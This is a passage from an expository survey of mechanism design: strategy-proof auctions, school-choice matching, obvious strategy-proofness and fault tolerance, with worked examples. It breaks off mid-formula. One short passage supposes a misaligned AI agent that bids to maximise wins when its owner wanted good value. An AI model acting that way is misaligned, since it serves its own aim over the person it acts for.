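# Designing institutions for participants who misunderstand the rules

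## Mechanisms, dominant strategies and ways of misunderstanding them

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules that will produce it even though each participant follows their own interest. Economists have used it to write the rules for radio-spectrum auctions, the clearinghouse that assigns American medical graduates to their first hospital jobs, and the systems cities use to assign children to public schools. The field goes back to Leonid Hurwicz, who in 1960 defined a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a pre-set rule assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. Sealed bids and ranked lists of schools are both messages in this sense. The outcome is who gets what and, where money changes hands, who pays.

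Rules matter so much because each participant has private information, above all about what a thing is worth to them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2007* (2007), a general reader's guide to the prize that Hurwicz shared with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, gives the example of a piano that Erika owns and Peter might buy. Both name a price simultaneously, and if Peter's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. If both named their true values, every worthwhile trade would happen. But Erika does better by asking a little more than the piano is worth to her, because she loses only the sales that would have gained her almost nothing and gets a better price on the rest. Peter offers a little less than his true value for the same reason.

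If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and one, then in the best outcome that straight-line bidding strategies allow, Peter and Erika trade only when the piano is worth at least 0.25 more to him than to her. Trade would benefit them in half of all possible pairings of values but happens in only 28 percent. The missed trades are the ones with the smallest gains, so only about 16 percent of the potential value is lost. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, even when nobody is confused, no mechanism with voluntary participation captures every gain in a situation like this, and none beats this result on average.

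### Equilibrium and dominant strategies

Erika and Peter's shaded prices form an equilibrium, which is a set of messages, one per participant, where each message is the sender's best given the messages of the others. A dominant strategy is stricter because it must do at least as well as any other strategy whatever the other participants do. A participant who has one can therefore ignore what the others do when choosing a strategy.

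A mechanism is strategy-proof if reporting one's true preferences is a dominant strategy for everyone. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, a survey of the field, writes the condition as an inequality. In lighter notation, let *t* be what a participant privately knows, *s* a misreport, *r* the reports of everyone else, and *F* the rule that turns reports into an outcome. Write *V* for the value of an outcome to a participant whose true information is *t*. Then

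$$V\big(F(t, r);\, t\big) \ge V\big(F(s, r);\, t\big)$$

must hold for every participant, every true *t*, every misreport *s* and every combination *r* of reports by the others. Most of the work is in that last "every". An equilibrium needs the inequality to hold only against what the others are in fact doing, or against what one expects them to do on average.

For a long time it hardly mattered whether participants could recognise a dominant strategy. Hurwicz (1973) pictured each participant setting dials on a console, where the dials represented the buying, offering and haggling of ordinary economic life. Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, calls this treating mechanisms as metaphors, and points out that people may haggle well without understanding an abstract model of haggling. In the 1990s, economists began to write rules that people would actually use. Participants were now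 medical students or parents filling in a form, possibly once in a lifetime, and whether they understood it became a practical question.

### Honest bidding in a second-price auction

In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the object is worth 10 to Ana, 7 to Ben and 4 to Cleo. If all three bid their values, Ana wins, pays 7 and gains 3.

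No bidder could have done better with a different bid. Ana pays the amount of Ben's bid, so lowering her own to 8 would save her nothing. If she lowered it to 6, she would lose the object to Ben and miss out on her gain of 3. Raising it to 15 would change nothing. Ben loses with an honest bid, as he would with any other bid below 10. To win, he would have to bid more than 10 and pay 10 for something worth 7 to him. Cleo would lose even more by winning, since a bid of 11 would get her the object at a loss of 6.

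That shows only that honest bidding is best when the others bid honestly, which makes it an equilibrium. To be a dominant strategy, it must be best whatever the others bid. Only the highest rival bid matters to Ben, because it determines whether he wins and what he pays. We can therefore fix his value at 7, vary the highest rival bid, and compare an honest bid with one that is too low and one that is too high.

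| Highest rival bid | Ben bids 5 | Ben bids 7 | Ben bids 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | wins, gains 3 | wins, gains 3 | wins, gains 3 |
| 6 | loses, gains 0 | wins, gains 1 | wins, gains 1 |
| 8 | loses, gains 0 | loses, gains 0 | wins, loses 1 |
| 10 | loses, gains 0 | loses, gains 0 | loses, gains 0 |

The honest column is never worse than its neighbours. The general proof has the same shape. Write *v* for the bidder's value and *p* for the highest rival bid. Overbidding changes the result only when *p* lies between *v* and the inflated bid, and there the bidder wins at a price above *v*. Underbidding changes it only when *p* lies between the lowered bid and *v*, and there the bidder misses a purchase that would have brought a gain of *v* − *p*. In every other case the result is the same as with an honest bid. (If *p* equals *v* exactly, winning and losing are both worth zero.)

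The proof is short, but to follow it a bidder must reason through cases that have not happened. As Li describes it, someone who loses track of the cases may be tempted to bid high to raise the chance of winning. Bidders don't need this reasoning in a clock auction, where the price climbs and each bidder only decides whether to stay or leave. Economists call this stricter property obvious strategy-proofness, meaning that wherever a participant could first deviate from honesty, the worst result of honesty is at least as good as the best result of deviating.

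### Deferred acceptance

Many allocation problems rule out money. Cities do not sell places in public schools, so they must assign them using students' ranked lists and each student's priority at each school. Applicants naturally worry that naming a college as their third choice will hurt their chances there, a concern Gale and Shapley (2013) raise on the first page of *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, a reprint of their 1962 paper. In response, they proposed deferred acceptance, in which applicants apply to schools in the order they ranked them and schools hold places provisionally until there are no more rejections.

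Take three students and three schools with one seat each.

| Student | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | North | East | West |
| Ben | North | West | East |
| Cleo | East | North | West |

North gives priority to Ben, then Ana, then Cleo. East's order is Ana, Cleo, Ben. West's order will turn out not to matter.

In the first round, Ana and Ben apply to North and Cleo applies to East. North holds Ben's application and rejects Ana's, while East holds Cleo's. In the second round, Ana applies to East, which rejects Cleo because Ana has higher priority. Cleo then applies to North, which rejects her because Ben has higher priority, and then to West, which has a free seat. No one else is rejected, so the provisional places become final, with Ben at North, Ana at East and Cleo at West.

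Ana applied to East one round after another student who had listed it first, but she still got the seat. The other student's hold on the seat was only provisional, and East compared the two by priority alone, regardless of where each had ranked it. If Ana had played safe by listing East first, she would still have ended up there. If Ben had preferred West, she would have missed out on a seat at North by playing safe.

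Boston used a different procedure until 2005. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) describes how the city permanently filled as many seats as it could from first choices before looking at second choices. With the same three students, Ben takes North and Cleo takes East in the first step. East is full by the time Ana's second choice is considered, so her higher priority there doesn't help her. She goes to West, the school she likes least. If she had listed East first, she would have got it. Under this procedure, an honest list can get a student a worse school, and the city's own school guide advised parents to consider less popular schools for a better chance at their "first choice".

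Cleo may still feel unfairly treated under deferred acceptance, because she got her last choice. No other list would have helped her, since Ben outranks her at North and Ana outranks her at East. Gale and Shapley call an assignment stable if no student and school would both prefer each other to what they got. They proved that deferred acceptance turns a student away only from schools that the student could not attend under any stable assignment, so every student does at least as well as in any other stable assignment. About twenty years later, Lester Dubins and David Freedman proved that students also cannot gain by misreporting their preferences, as did Alvin Roth.

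The guarantee that a truthful list is best covers only the side that makes the offers. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Stable Allocations and the Practice of Market Design* (2012) gives an example in which four hospital departments make offers to four medical students. If one of the students ranks the departments honestly, she ends up in oncology, her third choice. If she instead ranks surgery, her last choice, above oncology, she gets pediatrics, her second choice. This is because rejecting oncology sets off a chain of offers and rejections that leaves pediatrics without a student, and pediatrics then makes her an offer. Hardly anyone would spot this in advance, and she would need to know the other lists to be sure of it. According to Li, the American clearinghouse for medical graduates for years ran the version in which hospitals make the offers, while mistakenly assuring students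 that a truthful list was in their best interest.

### Serial dictatorship and top trading cycles

Two other procedures come up often in this field, and both are easier to understand. In a serial dictatorship, participants take turns choosing from what is left. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are choosing among three dormitory rooms, and they draw lots that put them in that order. Ana takes the corner room. Ben also wanted the corner room, so he takes his second choice, the garden room. Cleo gets the attic. Nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, because the rooms left at each person's turn depend only on the choices of the people before them. The outcome is also Pareto-efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Ana has her favourite, Ben could do better only by taking Ana's room, and Cleo could do better only by taking Ana's or Ben's.

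Top trading cycles is a mechanism for people who already own something. Each participant points to the holder of what they want most. Those in a closed loop trade and leave, and the rest point again. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each have a room. Ana wants Ben's, Ben wants Ana's, and Cleo also wants Ana's, with her own as second choice. Ana and Ben point at each other, swap and leave. Cleo can then point only to herself, so she keeps her room. Misreporting her preferences could not have got her into the loop, because Ana or Ben would have had to point at her, and her report doesn't affect where they point. She also could not end up worse off than she started, because she can always point to her own room.

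*Matching, Allocation, and Exchange of Discrete Resources* (Sönmez and Ünver, 2011) collects the theorems on serial dictatorship and top trading cycles. Both mechanisms are strategy-proof and Pareto-efficient. Jinpeng Ma proved in 1994 that, when everyone starts with one object, top trading cycles is the only mechanism that has both properties and leaves no one worse off than at the start. A variant for schools lets students trade their priorities instead of rooms, and the economists advising Boston offered the city both this variant and deferred acceptance.

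### What confusion does to an equilibrium

Sönmez and Ünver favor strategy-proof rules because participants need to work out only their own preferences, not anyone else's. This helps when one participant makes a mistake, because the others' best choices stay the same.

If the winner of the same auction instead pays their own bid, as in an ordinary sealed tender, bidding one's full value guarantees a gain of zero, so everyone bids below their value, which is called shading. With three bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and some common maximum, the equilibrium is to bid two-thirds of one's value. Ana, Ben and Cleo then bid about 6.7, 4.7 and 2.7, and the object goes to Ana, who values it most. But if Ben does not understand shading and bids his full 7, he wins, even though Ana values the object at 10. Ana made no error of reasoning, since her bid was the best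 response to opponents who follow the equilibrium. To protect herself, she would need to estimate how many bidders are confused and in which direction, and Cleo would need to estimate Ana's estimate.

In the second-price auction, Ben's confusion affects Ana in fewer ways. If he bids 9, she still wins but pays 9 instead of 7. If he bids 12, he wins at a price of 10 and she gets nothing. Other people's mistakes can also cost her money under a strategy-proof rule, but they cannot make her regret her bid, because to beat 12 she would have had to pay 12 for something worth 10 to her.

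When the buyer and seller in Li's piano trade split the difference between their offers, the seller's best price depends on what the buyer will offer. That depends on the buyer's beliefs about the seller's cost and about the seller's own beliefs, and so on. Li doubts that inexperienced people would find the equilibrium this way. If the seller instead names a price that the buyer can accept or reject, the buyer has a dominant strategy, and the seller only has to guess the buyer's value.

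That relief can reduce the gains from trade. When values are spread evenly between zero and one, the split-the-difference rule yields 84 percent of the possible gains if both sides play its best equilibrium, while the take-it-or-leave-it rule yields 75 percent. Whether the relief is worth losing nine percentage points depends on how likely real people are to play that equilibrium, which the theory does not predict.

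Confusion also affects some participants more than others. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Pathak and Sönmez (2008) analysed the old Boston procedure with two kinds of family, some who list schools sincerely and some who work out their best reply. In equilibrium, the sincere students in effect lose their priority to the strategic ones. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues report that this fairness concern was critical in the city's decision to change the rule.

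### Confusion, noise and other aims

Suppose Ben, who values the object at 7, bids 12 in the second-price auction. He may have failed to see his best choice because he noticed that a higher bid wins more often and that somebody else's bid sets the price, without asking which extra auctions he would win. Such mistakes are systematic, and many people may make the same one, so they do not cancel out across a crowd. However, a clearer explanation or a plainer format may correct them.

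Or he may have acted more or less at random, because he mistyped, was in a hurry or did not care. Next time he might bid 5. Explaining the auction to him again would do little good, but the designer can hope for a rule that limits the harm such accidents do to Ben and everyone else.

The third possibility is that Ben knows what he is doing. Ana is a competitor, and he wants her to pay as much as possible or go without. Honest bidding is dominant for a bidder who cares only about the object and the price, and the proof above assumed that Ben was such a bidder. If he instead wants to hurt Ana and expects her to bid 10, his best bid is just under 10, which costs him nothing and makes her pay almost 3 more. Teaching him the rules makes this worse, so it is risky to treat all odd behaviour as misunderstanding.

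A misaligned participant has aims that the designer did not intend. The term also covers someone who bids for another person but wants something different from what that person wants. An AI agent, an AI system that makes choices on its own or on a person's behalf, might misread the auction, answer erratically, or be misaligned, for example by understanding the auction perfectly but pursuing the number of wins when its owner wanted good value. Novikov dates the arrival of learning AI systems, as both participants in mechanisms and designers of them, to 2023.

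The three failures can look identical to the designer, who sees only a bid of 12. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues concede that they cannot know whether any particular family's list in Boston was its true one. Laboratory experiments solve part of the problem by telling each subject what the prize is worth to them, but a subject's motives can still be unclear. Li mentions two groups of economists who argue that some apparent errors in ranking tasks come from loss aversion, since a person who would be especially upset by a rejection from their favourite may have a reason not to rank it first.

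### What counts as cooperation

Economists count it as successful cooperation when people achieve joint gains they would otherwise miss, as they do by taking part in a well-chosen mechanism and reporting honestly to it. In ordinary speech, cooperating means setting aside some of one's own interest, and little of what Ana, Ben and Cleo did above was cooperative in that sense.

People may choose not to take part in a mechanism. Sönmez and Ünver describe a housing lottery, used at several American universities, in which students who already have a room must give it up before they can enter the draw for a better one. Because they may end up with a worse room, some students who would like to move stay put, and swaps that would have pleased everyone involved never happen. Atila Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez proposed moving a tenant to the front of the queue as soon as someone asks for their room, which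 guarantees the tenant a room at least as good as the old one. Stability also encourages participation in job markets. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Roth credited the success of the American medical clearinghouse to its stable assignments, because under unstable ones a hospital and a graduate who preferred each other to their assigned partners could have made a deal on the side.

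Cooperation also means contributing in a social dilemma, a situation in which each participant gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The standard example is paying towards a road that everyone will use. In the simplest version, played once, the dominant strategy is not to contribute, so someone who misses it helps pay for the road, which benefits the group. In a second-price auction, by contrast, a bidder who misses the dominant strategy can lower the total value that the auction creates but never raise it.

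## Theory: rules that demand less reasoning

### Where honesty can be a dominant strategy

A designer can choose from endlessly many sets of rules. The revelation principle, which Li credits to Allan Gibbard, Roger Myerson and others in the 1970s, makes the search manageable. In the sealed tender where the winner pays their own bid, three bidders in equilibrium each bid two-thirds of their value. The auctioneer could instead ask for their values and calculate those bids for them. Ana reports 10, the auctioneer enters a bid of 6.7 for her, and she wins and pays 6.7, as before. She has no reason to lie, because lying would only change her bid to one she could have made herself and chose not to. More generally, a designer can achieve any equilibrium outcome of a complicated procedure by asking people for their private information instead, with honesty as an equilibrium. If the original procedure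 gave everyone a dominant strategy, the new one is strategy-proof.

Almost no voting rules are strategy-proof. Suppose nine friends vote on where to eat. Four want Italian food, three want Thai, and two want Indian with Thai as their second choice. If everyone votes honestly, Italian wins with four votes. The two who want Indian food do better by voting for Thai, which then wins five to four. Another way of counting the votes might fix this case, but Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order, the only strategy-proof rule is dictatorship, in which one fixed person's favourite always wins.

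*Are Simple Mechanisms Optimal when Agents are Unsophisticated?* (Li and Dworczak, 2024) describes much of the later research as a search for settings with fewer possible preferences, where better rules are strategy-proof. Three housemates choosing a thermostat temperature may be in such a setting. Ana wants 18 degrees, Ben 20 and Cleo 23, and each likes a temperature less the further it is from their ideal. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. If the housemates set the thermostat to the middle of the three temperatures they report, Ana cannot lower it by reporting 10, because 20 is still in the middle. Reporting more than 20 would only move the temperature further from her ideal.

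The theorem doesn't apply to auctions and room allocations, for a similar reason. Ana cares which room she gets but not who gets the other two, and every bidder prefers to pay less, so most of the rankings the theorem allows for never occur.

Even in these settings, requiring strategy-proofness can sacrifice gains from trade. Börgers and Li (2018), in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, start from a theorem of Hagerty and Rogerson about trades like the sale of Erika's piano to Peter. If nobody has to trade and no outsider adds or removes money, the only strategy-proof rules are posted prices. The designer names a price without knowing what the piano is worth to either of them, and they trade if both agree. When values are spread evenly between zero and one, a price of 0.5 yields 75 percent of the possible gains, but a poor guess of 0.7 yields only 63 percent.

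### Worst case against best case

People in laboratory experiments bid honestly far more often in a clock auction than in a second-price auction, although the two are equivalent by the logic of the revelation principle. The auctioneer can ask each bidder in advance when they would leave and then run the clock on paper. The last bidder left pays the price at which the runner-up dropped out, which is the second-highest bid. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposed a definition that distinguishes the two formats.

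Write *h* for the honest strategy, *d* for a deviation from it, and *r* for everything outside the participant's control, meaning the moves of the others and any chance events. Let *u* be the participant's payoff. Honesty is obviously dominant if, at every point where *d* first departs from *h*,

$$\max_{r}\, u(d, r) \;\le\; \min_{r}\, u(h, r)$$

where *r* runs over everything still possible at that point. Ordinary dominance compares the two strategies case by case, with the same *r* on both sides. Here each side has its own *r*. The deviation gets its luckiest case and honesty its unluckiest, and honesty must still do at least as well.

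Ben values the object at 7. In a sealed second-price auction, he can deviate from honest bidding only when he submits his bid. If he bids 7, his worst outcome is to lose and gain nothing. If he bids 9, his best outcome is to win when nobody else bids more than a few cents, which gains him almost 7. The auction fails the test because the best result of deviating is better than the worst result of bidding honestly. A bid of 7 would have gained him just as much against the same low bids. But to notice this, Ben has to hold his rivals' bids fixed in his mind while he varies his own, and Li wanted a definition for people who don't do that.

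Suppose Ben is in a clock auction where the price has reached 4. If he leaves, he gets zero. If he stays and plans to leave at 7, the worst he can get is also zero, so leaving now cannot beat even the worst result of staying. Once the price passes 7, leaving still gives him zero, while staying means he either wins at a loss or leaves later with nothing. Honest bidding therefore passes the test at every price.

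Li also proved that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when it is dominant in every mechanism that a person with a particular kind of confusion could mistake for the real one. This person knows which results each action can lead to, but not how the results of different actions correspond case by case. Honest bidding is not obviously dominant in a second-price auction, because such a bidder could mistake the auction for a third-price one, in which the highest bidder pays the third-highest bid. In both, a bidder either wins at a price no higher than their bid or loses and pays nothing. But honesty is not always best in a third-price auction. If the item is worth 7 to Ben, Ana bids 10, and Cleo bids 4, Ben would lose with an honest bid, but he can bid 12, win, and pay 4.

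The same definition also matters for whether participants need to trust the auctioneer. After a sealed second-price auction, an auctioneer who has seen Ana's bid of 10 could pretend that somebody else bid 9.90. Ana can check only that she paid no more than she bid, so she may do better to bid less than the item is worth to her. In a clock auction, she should stay in until the price reaches 10, whether her rivals are real or invented. Li showed more generally that obviously strategy-proof mechanisms are the ones that a designer can run using only promises that each participant can check for themselves. Novikov reports a related result by Akbarpour and Li that a revenue-maximising auction cannot be sealed, strategy-proof and safe from undetectable cheating by the auctioneer all at once. Of these auctions, the only safe sealed one is the auction in which winners pay their own bid, and the only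 safe strategy-proof one is the ascending auction.

Obvious strategy-proofness also protects against groups who lie together, provided that they don't pay each other on the side. Somebody in the group must be the first to deviate, and at that moment the best that person can get by deviating is no better than the worst they can get by being honest. So the members cannot all gain.

If a single object must go to whoever values it most and only the winner pays, an auction is obviously strategy-proof only if it is ascending. Without those two conditions, a somewhat wider range of auctions qualifies, including those in which a buyer lowers its offers to sellers step by step. The American government used such an auction to buy back broadcasting rights from television stations.

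### Planning ahead

In his 2024 article, Li distinguishes three kinds of reasoning that people may need to see that honesty is in their interest: thinking through moves they cannot observe, planning their own later moves, and working out what other people believe. Obvious strategy-proofness removes only the need for the first.

He uses chess to show that an obviously dominant strategy can still be hard to find. From any position in which White can force a win, the winning strategy is obviously dominant, because its worst result is a win and no deviation can lead to anything better. But real players often miss such strategies, since finding one can take many moves of planning.

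Pycia and Troyan (2023), in *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, grade mechanisms by how many of their own future moves participants need to plan. The recommended action must be at least as good as any other whatever happens later, including whatever the participant does at moves too far ahead to plan. If participants can plan without limit, this requirement is the same as obvious dominance, and a winning strategy in chess meets it.

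If people can plan only one move ahead, the clock auction still qualifies but chess no longer does. At a price of 1, Ben sees that leaving gets him nothing, while staying and planning to leave at 2 gets him either nothing or the object for 1. When the price reaches 2, he uses the same reasoning to stay and plan to leave at 3. He continues this way until he leaves at 7, without ever thinking beyond the next price.

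If participants don't have to plan at all, the mechanism is essentially a menu. Each participant makes one choice that matters, from a list of options that may have prices attached. Shops with posted prices work this way, and so does a serial dictatorship in which people pick rooms in turn. If everyone instead submits a ranked list before drawing lots, the serial dictatorship is still strategy-proof, but not obviously so. An honest list could leave Ben with the attic if he draws the last place, while a list with the garden room on top could get him the garden room.

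Expecting less planning of people can limit the outcomes a designer can bring about, to a degree that depends on the setting. For a single object, Pycia and Troyan show that any outcome achievable with an obviously strategy-proof mechanism is also achievable when people plan only one step ahead. Removing that last step does rule out some outcomes. For example, if a seller offers the object to Ben at a posted price of 6 and he accepts, Ben gets it even though Ana would have paid up to 10.

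### Beliefs about other people

If no good strategy-proof rule exists, participants have to reason about each other, but a designer can limit that reasoning. Börgers and Li call a mechanism strategically simple if everyone can find a best strategy from their beliefs about what the others want, as long as they are sure that the others won't play dominated strategies. They don't need to consider what the others believe about them. A take-it-or-leave-it offer for the piano is strategically simple, but splitting the difference between two simultaneous offers is not.

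They improve on the posted price with a price cap: the seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer at or below a maximum set by the designer. With values spread evenly between zero and one, fixing the price at 0.7 yields 63 percent of the possible gains. Capping it at 0.7 yields 75 percent, as much as the best posted price, because sellers who value their pianos little will lower the price to make a sale more likely. The cap therefore partly protects the designer against a bad guess.

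Strategic simplicity also offers a way around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Suppose the chair of a committee picks two options from a long list and the other members choose between them by majority vote. With only two options left, members have nothing to gain by voting against their preference. The chair does have to strategise, since her favourite may lose to a popular rival, but she needs only an idea of what the members prefer. This rule is not a dictatorship in the everyday sense, because more than one person can influence the result.

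### Auctions that run for days

A practical drawback of clock auctions is that all the bidders must attend at the same time. Online platforms such as eBay let people bid whenever they like over several days. But they also show later visitors every earlier bid except the highest, which makes the auction no longer strategy-proof, meaning that honest bidding is no longer best against everything others might do. For example, suppose Cleo will bid 100 if the displayed price passes 5 before the last day, and otherwise will stay away. Ana would then do better to hold her bid back than to enter her true value early.

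Hardly anyone bids like Cleo, and *As-If Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* (Nagel and Saitto, 2025) uses that observation to define a weaker standard. A mechanism meets it under two conditions. First, each participant has a strategy that would be dominant if the others ignored what they see during the auction and acted only on their own private information. Second, when everyone follows such a strategy, nobody can gain by switching, even if they know the others' values. An unsophisticated bidder on eBay can then treat the auction as strategy-proof, and a sophisticated one has no reason to bid differently.

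This works only because eBay hides the highest bid. If the site displayed Ana's bid of 10, Ben, who values the item at 7, could not win at a profit, so he would not care whether he bid 7, 9 or nothing. His arbitrary choice would decide what Ana paid, and she might regret having bid early. When the top bid is hidden, Ben sees only losing bids, such as Cleo's 4. A bid of 9 might win and cost him more than 7, so he has a reason to stop at his true value. Nagel and Saitto prove that an auction of this type cannot show bidders more than eBay's does and still meet their standard.

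The guarantee is weaker, but bidders have fewer possibilities to consider and can more easily catch the platform breaking its own rules. The proof gives a good reason to use eBay's format, but it is not evidence that eBay chose the format for that reason.

### Why deferred acceptance has no clock version

Running a second-price auction with a clock makes it plain that the auction is strategy-proof. Deferred acceptance is also strategy-proof for students, but Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2015), in *Stable matching mechanisms are not obviously strategy-proof*, proved that in general no way of running it makes this plain. An example with three students and three schools shows why.

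| School | First priority | Second priority | Third priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
| East | Ben | Cleo | Ana |
| West | Cleo | Ana | Ben |

Ana likes East best, then North, then West. Suppose she reports this honestly, Cleo also ranks East first, and Ben ranks West first. East keeps Cleo and rejects Ana, who ends up at North. Now suppose Ana lists West, then East, then North, while Ben and Cleo both rank North first and West second. North keeps Ben and rejects Cleo. Cleo then applies to West, where she has priority over Ana, so Ana moves on to East, her favourite. The best result of lying is therefore better than the worst result of honesty. An honest list would also have got Ana into East in the second case, but she can see this only by comparing the two lists case by case.

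Replacing the lists with a series of smaller questions does not help, because some student has to answer the first question that makes a difference before the others have revealed anything relevant. The example is symmetrical, so Ben or Cleo would face the same problem as Ana. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski show that if priorities are random, large markets almost certainly contain three students and three schools in this pattern. They infer that better explanations may not prevent applicants' mistakes, which makes it more important that applicants trust the advice they get.

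Schools whose priorities nearly agree are an exception. If all schools rank the students identically, deferred acceptance gives the same result as a serial dictatorship, so the students can choose in turn. Ashlagi and Gonczarowski extend this to acyclic priorities. Priorities contain a cycle when one school ranks Ana above Ben and Ben above Cleo, while another ranks Cleo above Ana. If there are no cycles, the students form a queue of individuals and pairs, and the schools disagree only about the order within a pair.

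Suppose Ana and Ben are the pair at the front of such a queue. Ana is ahead of Ben at North but behind him at East and West. The clearinghouse asks Ana whether North is her favourite, and if it is, she gets the place immediately. If it isn't, she can safely say so, because nobody can take North from her while she waits to see what Ben does.

Thomas (2020), in *Classification of Priorities Such That Deferred Acceptance is Obviously Strategyproof*, identified every remaining exception. Priorities with a cycle allow an obviously strategy-proof version only when all schools but two rank the students involved identically, and those two differ from the rest in a prescribed way. In the earlier example of deferred acceptance, North's order was Ben, Ana, Cleo and East's was Ana, Cleo, Ben, which makes a cycle. West's order didn't affect the outcome in that example, but it determines whether an obviously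 strategy-proof version exists. Of the six possible orders for West, only Ana, Ben, Cleo allows one. In a city that gives priority to children who live near each school, the schools' orders will usually differ far more than this.

Other procedures have similar limits. Li proved that top trading cycles has no obviously strategy-proof version for three or more participants. Panda and Pramanik (2026), in *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts*, studied groups that choose among plans whose results depend on uncertain events. If the group must adopt any plan that everyone ranks first, the only obviously strategy-proof rule is dictatorship.

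### When a confusing rule serves the designer better

Jiangtao Li and Piotr Dworczak find that a confusing mechanism sometimes serves the designer better than the best simple one, even when participants are unsophisticated. They assume that participants avoid any strategy that is obviously worse than another. Participants may otherwise resolve their confusion in any way, including the one that is worst for the designer. (Jiangtao Li, who also wrote the paper on strategic simplicity with Tilman Börgers, is not the Shengwu Li who defined obvious dominance.)

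Their main example is a trading platform, with money amounts multiplied by 30 here to avoid fractions. The platform brings together two traders, either of whom may become the seller, and charges the buyer a fee of 10. The asset is worth 0 or 20 to Ana and 10 or 30 to Ben. There is a 40 percent chance that both values are low, a 40 percent chance that both are high, and a 10 percent chance of each of the two mixed cases.

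In the most profitable obviously strategy-proof mechanism, the platform first asks Ana whether she will sell at 0. If she refuses, it asks Ben whether he will sell at 10, and if he refuses too, there is no trade. Each accepts if their value is low. The platform misses its fee only when both values are high, so it earns 6 on average.

The platform could add a step in which Ana, after both refusals, may sell at 20. Ben would pay 30 including the fee, which is what the asset is worth to him when his value is high. A trade would then also take place when both values are high. But the extra step confuses Ana when her value is 0. If she sells at once, she gains nothing. If she refuses, she may get to sell at 20 later, or Ben may sell first and she has to pay 20 for something worthless to her. Neither choice is obviously better. The platform collects 10 either way, because somebody trades.

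When Ana's value is 0, Ben's is low four times out of five, so if he answers honestly, she loses 12 on average by refusing. The platform can guarantee its profit partly because Ana bears any loss from her confusion.

That objection is weaker against their voting example, in which the designer is risk-averse and cares about the worse-off of two voters. With three options *a*, *b* and *c* and every ranking equally likely, the best obviously strategy-proof rule is dictatorship. Li and Dworczak instead let the first voter choose *a*, choose *b*, or leave the second voter to pick between *a* and *c*. Only a first voter who ranks *c* over *b* over *a* is confused, because letting the second voter pick could bring their first or last choice, while *b* guarantees their second. Whatever these voters choose, the designer does better on average than under dictatorship. The gain comes from first voters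 who rank *c* over *a* over *b*, since they let the second voter pick and get their second choice at worst.

A rule counts as simple only if it is simple for everyone who might take part, so one unusual type of person can rule out an otherwise good mechanism. For example, setting a shared thermostat to the median of the reported temperatures is strategy-proof only among people with single-peaked preferences. A housemate who likes 18 or 23 degrees but hates 20 would not know what to report. If such people are rare, it may be better to accept their confusion than to let one person always choose the temperature.

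Li and Dworczak found the opposite for the sale of a single object, where no confusing mechanism can guarantee the seller more revenue than the best clock auction. A seller might still gain by letting bidders jump ahead of the clock, and loses nothing if nobody jumps. For example, when the price is 3, Ana might call out 9 and win, although she could have had the object for 7 by waiting. They acknowledge that confusing rules could discourage people from taking part, which would weaken the case for such rules in any of these settings.

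### How people actually reason

Every definition above assumes something about what people find difficult. Li's theorem identifies the strategies that someone who cannot reason case by case will recognise as dominant, but no theorem can establish how many bidders are like that, or whether an AI agent finds the same things hard. The definitions also only sort mechanisms into pass or fail. A designer who has to use deferred acceptance learns that it fails, but not whether two percent or twenty percent of applicants will misreport, or how much misreporting will hurt them.

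Designers also can't rely on their own sense of what is simple. Li points out that people trained in mechanism design find it hard to take the view of someone without their knowledge, and he calls for theories that experiments can test. His annotated reading list, *Simplicity in Mechanism Design* (2021), includes an experiment in which applicants were more likely to play optimally under deferred acceptance when they applied step by step than when they submitted a ranked list. None of the theories on the list explained this result. Nagel and Saitto later proposed that it occurs because step-by-step versions meet their as-if standard while showing applicants more along the way.

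Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch report in *Why people fail to see their dominant strategy in strategy-proof auctions* that what bidders learn from feedback depends largely on how the experimenters display it, not only on the information it contains. But two auctions that differ only in how they display the same information are equally simple by every definition above.

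## Theory: rules that tolerate error and malice

### When somebody else makes the mistake

Ana and Ben are choosing rooms in a serial dictatorship, and Ana goes first. She likes the corner room best, then the garden room, then the attic. Ben likes the garden room best, then the corner room, then the attic. If neither makes a mistake, both get their favourite. But if Ana misreads the floor plan and asks for the garden room, Ben gets the corner room. He made no mistake and couldn't have got the garden room by choosing differently. Both would gain by swapping, so the outcome isn't Pareto-efficient.

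As in the second-price auction, strategy-proofness makes honesty Ben's best choice whatever the others do, but their choices can still affect his result. In a serial dictatorship, one person's mistake can affect only those who choose later. Under deferred acceptance, it can spread more widely. Suppose that in the earlier example with three students and three schools, Ben's true favourite is West. If all three submit honest lists, they get their first choices, with Ana at North, Cleo at East and Ben at West. If Ben lists North first by mistake, North takes him and rejects Ana, Ana displaces Cleo at East, and Cleo ends up at West, her last choice. All three are worse off, and neither Ana nor Cleo could have done better by submitting a different list.

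### Fault-tolerant implementation

Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, looked for rules that deliver the right outcome even when some participants get things wrong. In his model, up to *k* of the *n* participants are faulty, meaning they may do anything. The designer and the other participants know *k*, but not how many participants are actually faulty, who they are, or what they will do.

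The designer recommends an action to everyone. The recommendations form a *k*-fault-tolerant equilibrium if following one's own is best even when up to *k* others ignore theirs. Write *a\** for recommended actions, *M* for any group of at most *k* others, and *R* for everyone else. Then

$$u_i(a_i^*,\, a_M,\, a_R^*) \ge u_i(a_i,\, a_M,\, a_R^*)$$

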